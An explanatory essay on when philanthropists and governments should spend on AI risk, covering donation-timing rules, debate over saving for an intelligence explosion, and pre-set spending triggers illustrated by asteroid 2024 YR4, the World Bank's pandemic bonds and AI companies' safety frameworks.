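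Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now out of date. They assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI work and growing by 20 percent a year, and they named the FTX Foundation as a leading funder in the year its funding collapsed. Their range of 5 to 35 percent is therefore not advice for 2026, but their explanation of why difficulty can either speed up or slow down spending doesn't depend on those inputs.

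A faster schedule may also matter less than one would expect from the percentages. The best schedule usually did only 5 to 15 percent better than spending each year's returns and keeping the capital. The largest gains came when AGI was likely to arrive soon and a funder who wrongly saved would run out of time to correct the mistake.

### Dickens's rule for uncertain timelines

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) offers a much simpler rule. Michael Dickens had put a large sum from a technology start-up into a charitable fund and wanted to know how much to give each year. The rule assumes the money will be useless after the singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition.

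If Dickens knew when the critical period would come, the rule would be to give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts have longer to produce further benefits, while later gifts can draw on better information. Dickens didn't know which advantage was greater, so the rule spreads the money evenly.

Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Dickens divides the money in half, spending one half over five years and the other over ten. The first half provides 10 percent of the original sum each year and the second provides 5 percent, so the donor gives 15 percent a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five. If the singularity comes after five years, a quarter of the money is wasted.

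With more possible dates, the plan divides the money among them in proportion to their probabilities and spreads each date's portion evenly over the years from the start to that date. The amount for a given year is the sum of that year's shares for all the dates still ahead. Dickens tried two smooth probability distributions for the date, each with a median of seven years. In both cases, the recommended amount was about 20 percent of the money in the first year and less in each later year.

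Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation. After one year, 85 percent of the money is left, and the two possible dates are four and nine years away. If new evidence has raised the chance of the earlier date to 80 percent, the donor should give

85 × (0.8/4 + 0.2/9) = 18.9

percent of the original sum that year. If the evidence has lowered the chance to 20 percent, the donor should give 11.8 percent. The donor doesn't need to decide in advance which news would matter, because anything that changes the odds changes the next gift.

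Recalculating the split every year causes a donor to spend money earlier, even if the odds haven't changed. After a year, the original plan has 40 percent of the starting sum left for the short scenario and 45 percent for the long one. If the donor still thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and divides the remaining 85 percent equally, some money moves from the long scenario to the short one. Repeating this every year raises annual giving from 15 percent of the starting sum in the first year to 21 percent in the fifth, and leaves 15 percent for the second five years instead of 25. A donor who wants to keep to the original plan should move money between the two scenarios only when the odds change.

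Dickens leaves out several things, including investment returns and the possibility of a slow transition during which money still matters. One reader objected that funds betting on AI could plausibly return 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens, who normally assumes 5 percent after inflation, replied that past success is a poor reason to expect high returns to continue, since other investors can see it too. Another reader gives more now because they expect other people's donations to grow. These two points became central to a larger argument a few months later.

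### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill argued in 2026 that large philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, while AI is rapidly improving AI. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the case, which he made in a conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organisation. In his view, investors who take AI seriously might multiply their money 10 to 100 times, because the market hasn't yet priced in AI's future effects. Philanthropists also need not spend their money before AGI arrives, since there may be much to do during the explosion.

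A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5 percent of its current budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from Manifund, an organisation that helps donors fund charitable projects. The reply recommends 30 to 50 percent. If the giving were spread evenly from August 2026, when the reply was circulating, the donor would give 9 to 15 percent of the original sum a year under Manifund's recommendation, compared with 1.5 percent under MacAskill's figure. Dickens's rule with even odds on five or ten years would spend about half the money by the end of 2029.

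The two sides disagree less than these percentages suggest. In the conversation Manifund quotes, MacAskill thinks donors should still fund the good opportunities they see today, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that spending now to give more effectively later will often be best. Manifund replies that such spending looks much like ordinary grants, because most good grants also build organisations that can use more money later.

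Manifund thinks far more is already worth funding. Its main example is the 2026 American election, on which it expected total spending of $20 billion. The election is an opportunity with a fixed date, but it suits individual donors better than foundations because American law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own grant programme, so it would benefit if donors spent early.

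### Investment returns and other donors' money

A tenfold return would outweigh most reasons to spend now, so the decision depends heavily on whether donors can expect one. MacAskill's argument holds only if the market still underestimates AI after several years of very high returns. That is possible, since Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. But share prices can be right even when forecasters are wrong, and a company can transform the economy without its shareholders keeping the profits.

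One advantage of saving in AI shares is that they are likely to rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when a funder worried about AI would most want extra money. Ordinary shares are less closely tied to the danger.

Manifund accepts that the returns from waiting might be very high, but objects that other donors would receive them too. Suppose a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. Manifund expects new donors to bring in $100 billion a year, nearly all from AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, the donor who waited will have $10 billion, but the new donors will be giving $1 trillion a year, so the first donor's share will fall from half to about 1 percent. Replying to a reader, Manifund granted that AI shares may easily beat the wider market, but repeated that philanthropic giving would grow much more.

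The $100 billion figure may be too high, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives a smaller one in its headline. But even if new donors had only $10 billion a year to give before the tenfold rise, the waiting donor's share would fall to about 9 percent.

Others in the field had made the same point. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman considered giving more than his usual half of income because many Anthropic employees with similar priorities might soon be rich. At the time, the median date on a prediction market for Anthropic going public was June 2027.

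*We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new wealth, still on paper, will become grants slowly and unevenly, and urges smaller donors to fund neglected projects now that the largest funders will pass over. The promised money might also never arrive, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund discovered in 2022. Savings would help a funder if half the expected donors changed their minds. That possibility is a good reason to hold a small reserve, but a weak reason to hold 95 percent.

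### Lead times

The new wealth will do less good if no organisations are ready to use it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives this as a reason for spending faster. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder values money that reaches them today more than money that reaches them in two years. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

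Coefficient Giving's experience also shows that a funder can cut the time it takes to approve a grant. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute will still need to find the mathematicians and teach them the subject, which it could not do in 12 days even with a larger grant made in an emergency.

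Grantmakers are scarce. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill important gaps, which takes far more staff time per dollar. A funder that tried to spend half its money without enough staff would probably choose worse projects. According to Forethought's summary, overspending could also attract grifters or distort the field. But new grantmakers need practice, so a funder that waits until 2030 to make large grants will have the same shortage then.

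MacAskill answers that AI could remove the shortage of people. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, a foundation could buy a thousand researchers' worth of work without hiring anybody. Forethought lists biodefence, information security and the study of how AI models work internally as fields that could use such labour. A funder who adapted to the new prices faster than large institutions might also find bargains.

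AI labour would make money saved for the critical period much more useful, but only for work that consists mostly of thinking. AI researchers could look for weaknesses in a safety method overnight. They couldn't shorten the time patients in a clinical trial need to take a drug, or give officials from rival countries years of experience working together. MacAskill shares part of this doubt, and worries that the argument might fail if learning to run philanthropy well takes many rounds of real-world experience that AI labour can't shorten.

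In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to a superintelligent AI that shares human aims. They separate these from problems that arise before such an AI exists and opportunities that disappear early. A funder could sort its projects the same way. It could first make grants to train inspectors or negotiate safety rules, and keep money back for large research projects that AI may soon be able to do cheaply.

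### Whether human spending will still matter

Manifund's most basic objection is that humans may already have lost control in a world where AI runs foundations and solves safety problems. It would rather spend while people still have some power over events. A comment on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes a harsher version from Zvi, who argues that by the time the savings were available, people would either be dead or have lost, or be winning and have plenty of money.

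Zvi's list leaves out the case that matters most to MacAskill, in which humanity survives but the outcome is still undecided. In a later conversation, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the problems that would remain even if AI did not take over. A world could avoid extinction and still end up permanently much worse than it might have been. Someone who thinks this is likely has more reason to save than someone who wants only to prevent extinction, because the choices that decide how good the future will be may come later.

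The next table combines the main points of disagreement by multiplying the growth of the money, the chance that money can still help, and the effect of a dollar spent late relative to one spent today. The tenfold return is MacAskill's lower figure, and the other numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Growth of the money | Chance that money can still help | Effect of each late dollar | Value of saving $1 |
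|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns for four years | 1.2 times | 60% | 50% | $0.36 |
| Tenfold return, other giving unchanged | 10 times | 60% | 50% | $3.00 |
| Tenfold return, other giving also grows tenfold | 10 times | 60% | 5% | $0.30 |
| The same, but AI labour creates ten times as many good projects | 10 times | 60% | 50% | $3.00 |

High returns alone don't justify saving. If other donors own the same shares, saving is worthwhile only if the number of good projects grows about as fast as the money available for them. MacAskill expects AI labour to make this happen. It could, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A funder that saved nearly everything would be relying on AI becoming good enough to replace whole research teams while humans could still direct it and check its work.

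According to Forethought's summary, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with $100,000 can put all of it into the best project available today. A donor with $10 billion would soon run out of excellent projects and have to fund weaker ones, so it has more reason to reserve its last billion than its first.

A reserve held for many years also depends on its owners keeping their promises. People who intend to give away a fortune in ten years may by then want to keep it, or their values may have changed. MacAskill and Davidson considered having donors give their money irrevocably to independent foundations with a fixed constitution. That protects the purpose of the money, but a constitution written in 2026 might prevent the trustees from responding to a danger its drafters had not imagined.

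Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, is spending now rather than holding its money back. Most of that money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a spend-down rate, at which they would give money away fast enough to use up their fortune. Coefficient Giving is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, but it considers most of its grants worth making even if that takes much longer than it expects.

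## Triggers and spending rules set in advance

A fund that keeps money for a critical period has to recognise that period when it comes. Its trustees could write down beforehand what evidence would lead them to release money, and how much they would release. Governments and companies can make the same kind of rule for emergency programmes and safety measures.

Judging each piece of news as it arrives lets a funder use everything it knows, including evidence that nobody foresaw. But it takes time, and the people judging may be frightened or under pressure from someone who would lose from the decision. With a single trigger, the funder decides in advance to make one specific change when an indicator reaches a chosen level. With a graded schedule, it decides in advance how much to spend at each level of the indicator.

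A single trigger suits an all-or-nothing action, such as launching a spacecraft, but it works badly for grants. Suppose the foundation will add $20 million a year when its estimate of the risk from AI reaches 20 percent. It would add nothing at 19 percent and the full $20 million at 21 percent, though two careful advisers could easily differ by that much. Under the earlier assumptions about what an extra dollar achieves, the foundation should instead add $20 million for each doubling of the estimate. Starting from 10 percent, it would add $18.5 million at 19 percent and $21.4 million at 21 percent, so a small error in the estimate would cause only a small error in the budget.

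### When a sign is worth acting on

The simplest trigger compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would avert. Let C be the cost, L the loss averted if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs pL on average. It is therefore worth acting when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

L covers only the harm that the action would prevent. If a programme prevents half of a loss, L halves and the trigger doubles.

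Suppose the government in the two-world example can buy an emergency programme for $1 billion. The programme averts a loss of $5 billion in the high-risk world and achieves nothing in the low-risk world, so the trigger is a 20 percent chance of being in the high-risk world. That chance is 10 percent beforehand, 40 percent if the warning sign appears and 4.7 percent if it doesn't. The government should therefore buy the programme only if the sign appears.

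The table shows why it should act on the sign even though 60 percent of the sign's appearances come from the low-risk world, where the money is wasted.

| Policy | Average spending | Average loss not averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Always act | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Act if the sign appears | $150 million | $200 million | $350 million |
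| Act only in the high-risk world, if the government could identify it | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

On average, acting on the sign costs $90 million in false alarms and $60 million in real ones, and responding to the real ones averts $300 million of losses.

This sign can change the decision only if C/L lies between 4.7 and 40 percent. Above 40 percent, the programme isn't worth funding even after the sign appears, and below 4.7 percent, the government should fund it without waiting. The loss from human extinction is so large that many programmes fall below 4.7 percent, probably including Shulman and Thornley's package. A trigger is then useful mainly for choosing between programmes that compete for the same money, and C should be the good the money would do elsewhere.

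Cheaper actions have lower triggers. An agency facing a possible loss of $10 billion could justify spending $10 million on extra measurements when the probability of the loss is 0.1 percent, if the measurements made it possible to avert the loss. A $1 billion programme would need a probability of 10 percent. A sensible rule therefore often has several triggers, starting with the cheapest response.

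### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have a rule of this kind for asteroids, and used it in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but not threaten humanity's survival.

The rule for responding to asteroids has two thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, starts to consider missions when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact within 50 years.

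Three centres calculate the probability independently: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN began preparing its notice only once all three agreed that the chance had passed 1 percent. It sent the notice on 29 January 2025, when the chance was 1.3 percent. According to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, this was the first asteroid to meet the criteria since the UN adopted its resolution on the subject in 2015, and the UN formally notified all its member states.

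IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) puts the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth at a peak of 3.1 percent on 18 February and at 0.004 percent five days later. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. As in the earlier example, the probability rose while the Earth was still within the shrinking line of possible positions and collapsed once it was outside.

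Anyone who expected the rise to continue would have been misled. By conservation of expected evidence, an estimate of 1.3 percent has at most a 42 percent chance of ever reaching 3.1 percent. Even at the peak, there was a 97 percent chance that the asteroid would miss and the estimate would fall to zero.

The notice mainly led to better observations. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the asteroid was already fading when IAWN announced the threat. Telescopes about two metres across followed it until a full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. After that, only larger telescopes could usefully track it, and time on those is scarce. IAWN had observers share their observing plans, which reduced duplication but still left more than one observatory to check each result. On 19 February, measurements from the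 Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimated chance of impact.

SMPAG discussed the asteroid on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6 percent. SMPAG says it decided that recommending specific missions was premature and planned to look again by early May. This was reasonable, because a few more weeks of observation were likely to show, at little cost, whether the asteroid would hit. At 1.6 percent, a $500 million mission would have been worth funding only if it would prevent more than $31 billion in losses from an impact.

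Waiting past April would have been much harder to defend, because the asteroid would then be too faint to observe from the ground until 2028. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), which describes a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, 2028 would be too late to prepare a deflection mission. If the chance of impact had still been 3 percent in April, governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft they would probably never need.

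### The possible lunar impact

When astronomers ruled out a collision with Earth, NASA still gave the asteroid a 1.7 percent chance of hitting the Moon. Debris from such an impact could have endangered satellites and astronauts. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025 raised the estimate to about 4 percent.

Barbee (2025) assessed possible missions and found that deflecting the asteroid looked impractical. The best opportunities to send a spacecraft to examine it were in late 2028, which left about three years to develop one. A government that waited until 2028 for new ground-based observations would have had almost no time left to build the spacecraft.

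Better measurements ruled out the possibility that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. Astronomers had found two brief opportunities in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might be able to see it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Before these observations, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres from the Earth along the line of its possible positions, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. It would hit the Moon if the true distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres, which has a probability of about 4 percent on a bell curve.

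The new data moved the best estimate to 280,610 kilometres and cut the standard error to 720. A lunar impact would now require the estimate to be off by 28 standard errors. NASA (2026) stressed that only astronomers' knowledge had changed. Astronomers had the answer two years before telescopes on the ground could have supplied it.

The rule worked well. Independent centres made the measurements, and the space agencies and observatories responded mostly by reassigning telescope time. IAWN issued its warning as promised. When the chance of impact fell below 1 percent on 21 February, it kept checking for three days before declaring the threat over. But the rule was not tested under much pressure, because it required little spending and the danger disappeared before anyone had to pay for a mission.

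### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic, as part of a facility meant to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. Reinsurers provided additional cover.

An outside company, AIR Worldwide, checked whether the outbreak met the bonds' conditions on size, spread and growth. The bonds also could not pay out until at least twelve weeks after the outbreak began. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reports that the World Bank set the start of covid at 31 December 2019, which ruled out any payment before late March. By 22 March, the World Health Organization had counted more than 292,000 cases in 187 countries.

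The last condition concerned how fast cases were growing in low- and middle-income countries. According to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*, the outbreak met it on 31 March, but AIR Worldwide did not report this until 17 April. Ten days later, a committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. According to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low income countries* (2020), reported cases in the poorest countries rose from 4,653 when the outbreak met the conditions to 35,195 on 24 April, so they had grown more than sevenfold before the committee allocated any money. The transfers were complete by 30 September (World Bank, 2020).

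Investors could not refuse to pay, because a contract set the conditions and an outsider checked them. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that bondholders lost $132.5 million and that the total payment was the maximum for a coronavirus. But nobody could release the money early, even when it was obvious that a pandemic had begun. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second sale after criticism of the delay, according to Radio Jamaica News' *World Bank shelves plan for second sale of pandemic bonds*.

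Requiring several conditions at once is a common cause of such delays. Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true early in a real pandemic and a 20 percent chance in a minor outbreak. If all three must hold, the rule releases money early in only 51 percent of real pandemics and by mistake in 0.8 percent of minor outbreaks. If any two are enough, it releases money early in 90 percent of real pandemics and by mistake in about 10 percent of minor outbreaks.

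Investors prefer the first version because every mistaken payment costs them money, while countries that need help quickly would prefer the second. A compromise would release a small share of the money when two conditions hold and the rest when all three do.

### AI companies' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that tie safety measures to what their models can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place once a model has those abilities.

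These rules have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with such weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Acting on that possibility fits the trigger formula, since the safeguards cost far less than the harm they might prevent.

AI companies have also weakened their rules under pressure. About a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the company's systems. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short.

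An AI company usually measures its own model and bears the cost of a delay, so it has a reason to find that the model is below the threshold. When OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its own incidents, it also decided for itself when to resume. By contrast, the people calculating the asteroid's impact probability had nothing to gain from a lower figure, and AIR Worldwide did not have to pay out on the bonds it assessed.

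Outside checks on AI companies are growing but still leave gaps. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes an accord that six AI and chip companies reached with the White House in September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess the controls. The accord does not set an amount of computing power for safety research. Anthropic has told investors that it sometimes delays or limits releases so that safety measures can keep up. Its estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety relies on staff's best-effort labels for a single week, which would be a weak basis for an audit.

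### A speed limit that needs no promise

A promise never to change a rule is hard to believe, because companies and governments often have good reasons to change rules as they learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under certain conditions, a regulator can avoid this problem with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives.

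Suppose expanding a technology would bring society $10 billion if the technology is safe and cost society $40 billion if it is harmful. If q is the probability that it is harmful, expansion is worthwhile when 10(1 − q) > 40q, that is, when q is below 20 percent. A regulator who puts q at 30 percent should keep the cap where it is. If another year of evidence lowers q to 15 percent, the regulator should raise the cap.

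Now suppose the company would bear only half of the harm. It would want to expand whenever q was below 33 percent, so without the cap it would expand too soon. But if its own tests convince it that q is 40 percent, it will hold back even when the regulator allows it to expand. Society also benefits, because anything alarming enough to stop the company would stop someone who cared about all of the harm.

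The main idea of the proof is that, in the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the result is as good as if the regulator controlled the technology. Any extra knowledge the company has can only improve the result. The regulator therefore gets the best possible guarantee without needing to know how the company learns or exactly how much it cares about harm.

The regulator also doesn't have to promise to keep to the cap, because at every date it is what the regulator would choose anyway, given the evidence and how far the technology has already gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace.

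The result requires that the company know at least as much as the regulator and be more willing than society to take risks. The technology must also be impossible to scale back, and the regulator must be able to enforce the cap completely. A tax or a different cap could do better on average if the regulator knew more about the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it. A regulator that gives in to lobbying could also raise the cap without new evidence, but Koh and Sanguanmoo rule this out by assuming that the regulator acts for society.

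### Gan's fixed share for safety research

With a fixed budget, the regulator doesn't have to keep revising the rule, but must choose the budget before knowing how well safety research works. Gan asks how much worse the outcome is as a result. The model again covers 18 months of rapid AI progress, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A company divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and customers. At full speed, safety research gets 5 percent.

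Gan considers 13 sets of assumptions about safety research, which vary in such things as how productive it is and whether its findings carry over to stronger models. A regulator picks one constant division of computing power before learning which set is true, and tries to minimise its largest possible regret. Regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would have been under the best constant division for the true assumptions.

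The regulator also limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. With that limit, in the ten cases where safety research does not make AI more capable, choosing the division in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. The increase is small because the regulator knows beforehand how much service customers will lose under each division, and because roughly the same division is best whether safety research proves strong or weak.

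The result changes if safety research also speeds up AI. Moving computing power to safety then causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about this effect would choose more safety research. A regulator who doesn't know can raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning in advance whether the effect exists would remove that increase, but learning only whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

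If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe under the constant rule is 99 percent, and the rule's regret is low because no division available to the regulator would do much better. A constant share is also worse than one that changes over time. If safety research works as Gan's main scenario assumes, the best constant share that takes computing power only from customers is about 15 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Giving safety about 26 percent until AI is three tenths of the way to the final milestone, and 5 percent afterwards, lowers it to 52.1 percent, and a twelve-stage schedule lowers it to 51.0 percent.

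A single trigger therefore achieves more than four fifths of the detailed schedule's gain over a constant share. It works because safety knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. A rule that delays funding for safety research until AI becomes dangerous reverses this order.

### Signs that arrive too late

A trigger must leave enough time to respond. If an indicator doubles every d months, protection takes l months to prepare and the danger begins at level D, the trigger should be no higher than

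D × 2^(−l/d).

METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026. If a danger began at a certain time horizon and the safeguards took a year to build, work on them would have to start when models reached a tenth of that horizon. With a doubling time of seven months, work could start when models reached three tenths of it. A trigger that was early enough in 2025 could therefore be too late in 2026.

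An earlier trigger causes more false alarms, so the first response should be cheap. A funder can also pay for faster measurement before the indicator reaches its trigger, as the astronomers did when they used the Webb telescope. With the pandemic bonds, 17 days passed between the outbreak meeting the last condition and the official report of it. Daily calculations and an automatic first payment would have cost little compared with the harm from that delay.

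### Indicators that people can manipulate

People who stand to gain or lose from an indicator have a reason to influence it. If a law required AI companies to use a quarter of their computing power for safety research, they could relabel other research as safety work. A company can also choose easier tests, or test a model without the tools that users will give it. An indicator can mislead even when everyone is honest. A country that did few covid tests would have reported few cases, however many people were ill.

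Outside measurement helps if the outsiders see enough evidence and can publish what they find. METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly met this standard because the company removed material before publication. A rule can also combine measures that are hard to manipulate together, such as test results, records of computing use and incident reports. A rule triggered by any two of three alarming signs is safer than one that requires all three, because a company would have to hide at least two signs to avoid triggering it.

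The chance of catastrophe is in principle the best indicator, but it may be the hardest to observe. Gan compares rules for slowing AI by what a regulator would need to see. To enforce a pause, the regulator must know that nobody is using computing power to improve models. To enforce a ceiling of about 1 percent on the monthly chance of catastrophe, it needs outside assessors to estimate that chance directly, and experts disagree enormously about it.

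### False alarms and fading attention

A good trigger can produce many false alarms, and people may then stop responding to it. If ten asteroids each reached a 3.1 percent chance of impact, the chance that all ten would miss would be 73 percent. A specialist quoted in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) expects such low-level alerts to become common.

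Whoever sets the trigger should therefore publish the expected share of false alarms beforehand, so that officials can judge whether the trigger needs correcting. If they expect 60 percent of alarms to be false, they won't conclude from two false alarms that the system is broken. They should conclude that after twenty in a row, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 27,000 if the estimate were right.

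Budgets can also rise in a panic and fall once attention moves on. Suppose the yearly danger is constant, and the good done by an extra dollar again halves with every $20 million spent in the same year. A government that spends $10 million a year for ten years achieves about three times as much as one that spends nothing for nine years and $100 million in the tenth. Fixing a minimum budget for several years gives most of this benefit, and a trigger can raise spending above that minimum when the danger rises.

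### Thresholds that move

People who set a threshold are often most tempted to change it just as the indicator reaches it. Sometimes they are right to, because they have learned that the threshold was in the wrong place. A useful test is whether they would have made the same change if the indicator had been far below the threshold.

One safeguard is to make it easier to increase protection than to reduce it. A company could be free to tighten its rules at once but have to publish its reasons, get an outsider's approval and wait three months before loosening them. A funder could let its trustees release money before a trigger is met but require a second opinion if they want to withhold it afterwards. The power to release money early would have helped with the pandemic bonds, whose rule did not allow it.

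People will also abandon a rule that becomes impossible to keep. Gan considers a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly danger and the delay to any AI milestone, which can be at most 12 months. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need about 17 of the maximum 30 months to make the final model safe enough. If the research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company would need 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. The regulator should therefore say in advance which promise has priority.

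### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

If a funder uses the same threshold to start and stop a programme, small changes in an estimate can make it do both repeatedly. Separate thresholds prevent this, and the trigger formula justifies them when starting a programme costs more than continuing it. Suppose a testing programme costs $30 million in its first year, including setup, and $10 million a year afterwards, and would avert a loss of $200 million a year if the danger is real. The programme is worth starting when the probability that the danger is real is above 30/200, or 15 percent, and worth continuing until that probability falls below 10/200, or 5 percent.

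A funder can set a lower threshold for closing a programme than for starting it, so that an estimate moving between 11 and 13 percent doesn't change spending. With a single threshold of 12 percent, the funder might hire and dismiss the same staff several times. The gap between the two thresholds should depend on how often the danger is likely to return. If closing the programme would mean paying the set-up cost again in a few years, the lower threshold should be below 5 percent.

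### Capacity before cash

A trigger can release money in a day, but training people and building equipment take longer. The response to 2024 YR4 was fast because the telescopes, the orbit centres and the warning network already existed. SMPAG had also been meeting every week since August 2024 to practise its response to an imaginary asteroid.

A funder can work out whether such preparation is worth its cost. Suppose a trigger would release $20 million for emergency safety tests during a dangerous year, but hiring the testers would take six months, so only half the work would be done in time. Keeping a small team ready would prevent the loss of about $10 million worth of testing. If the team costs $1 million a year, it is worth funding when the chance of needing it in any year is above 10 percent, or at lower odds if it does useful work in the meantime.
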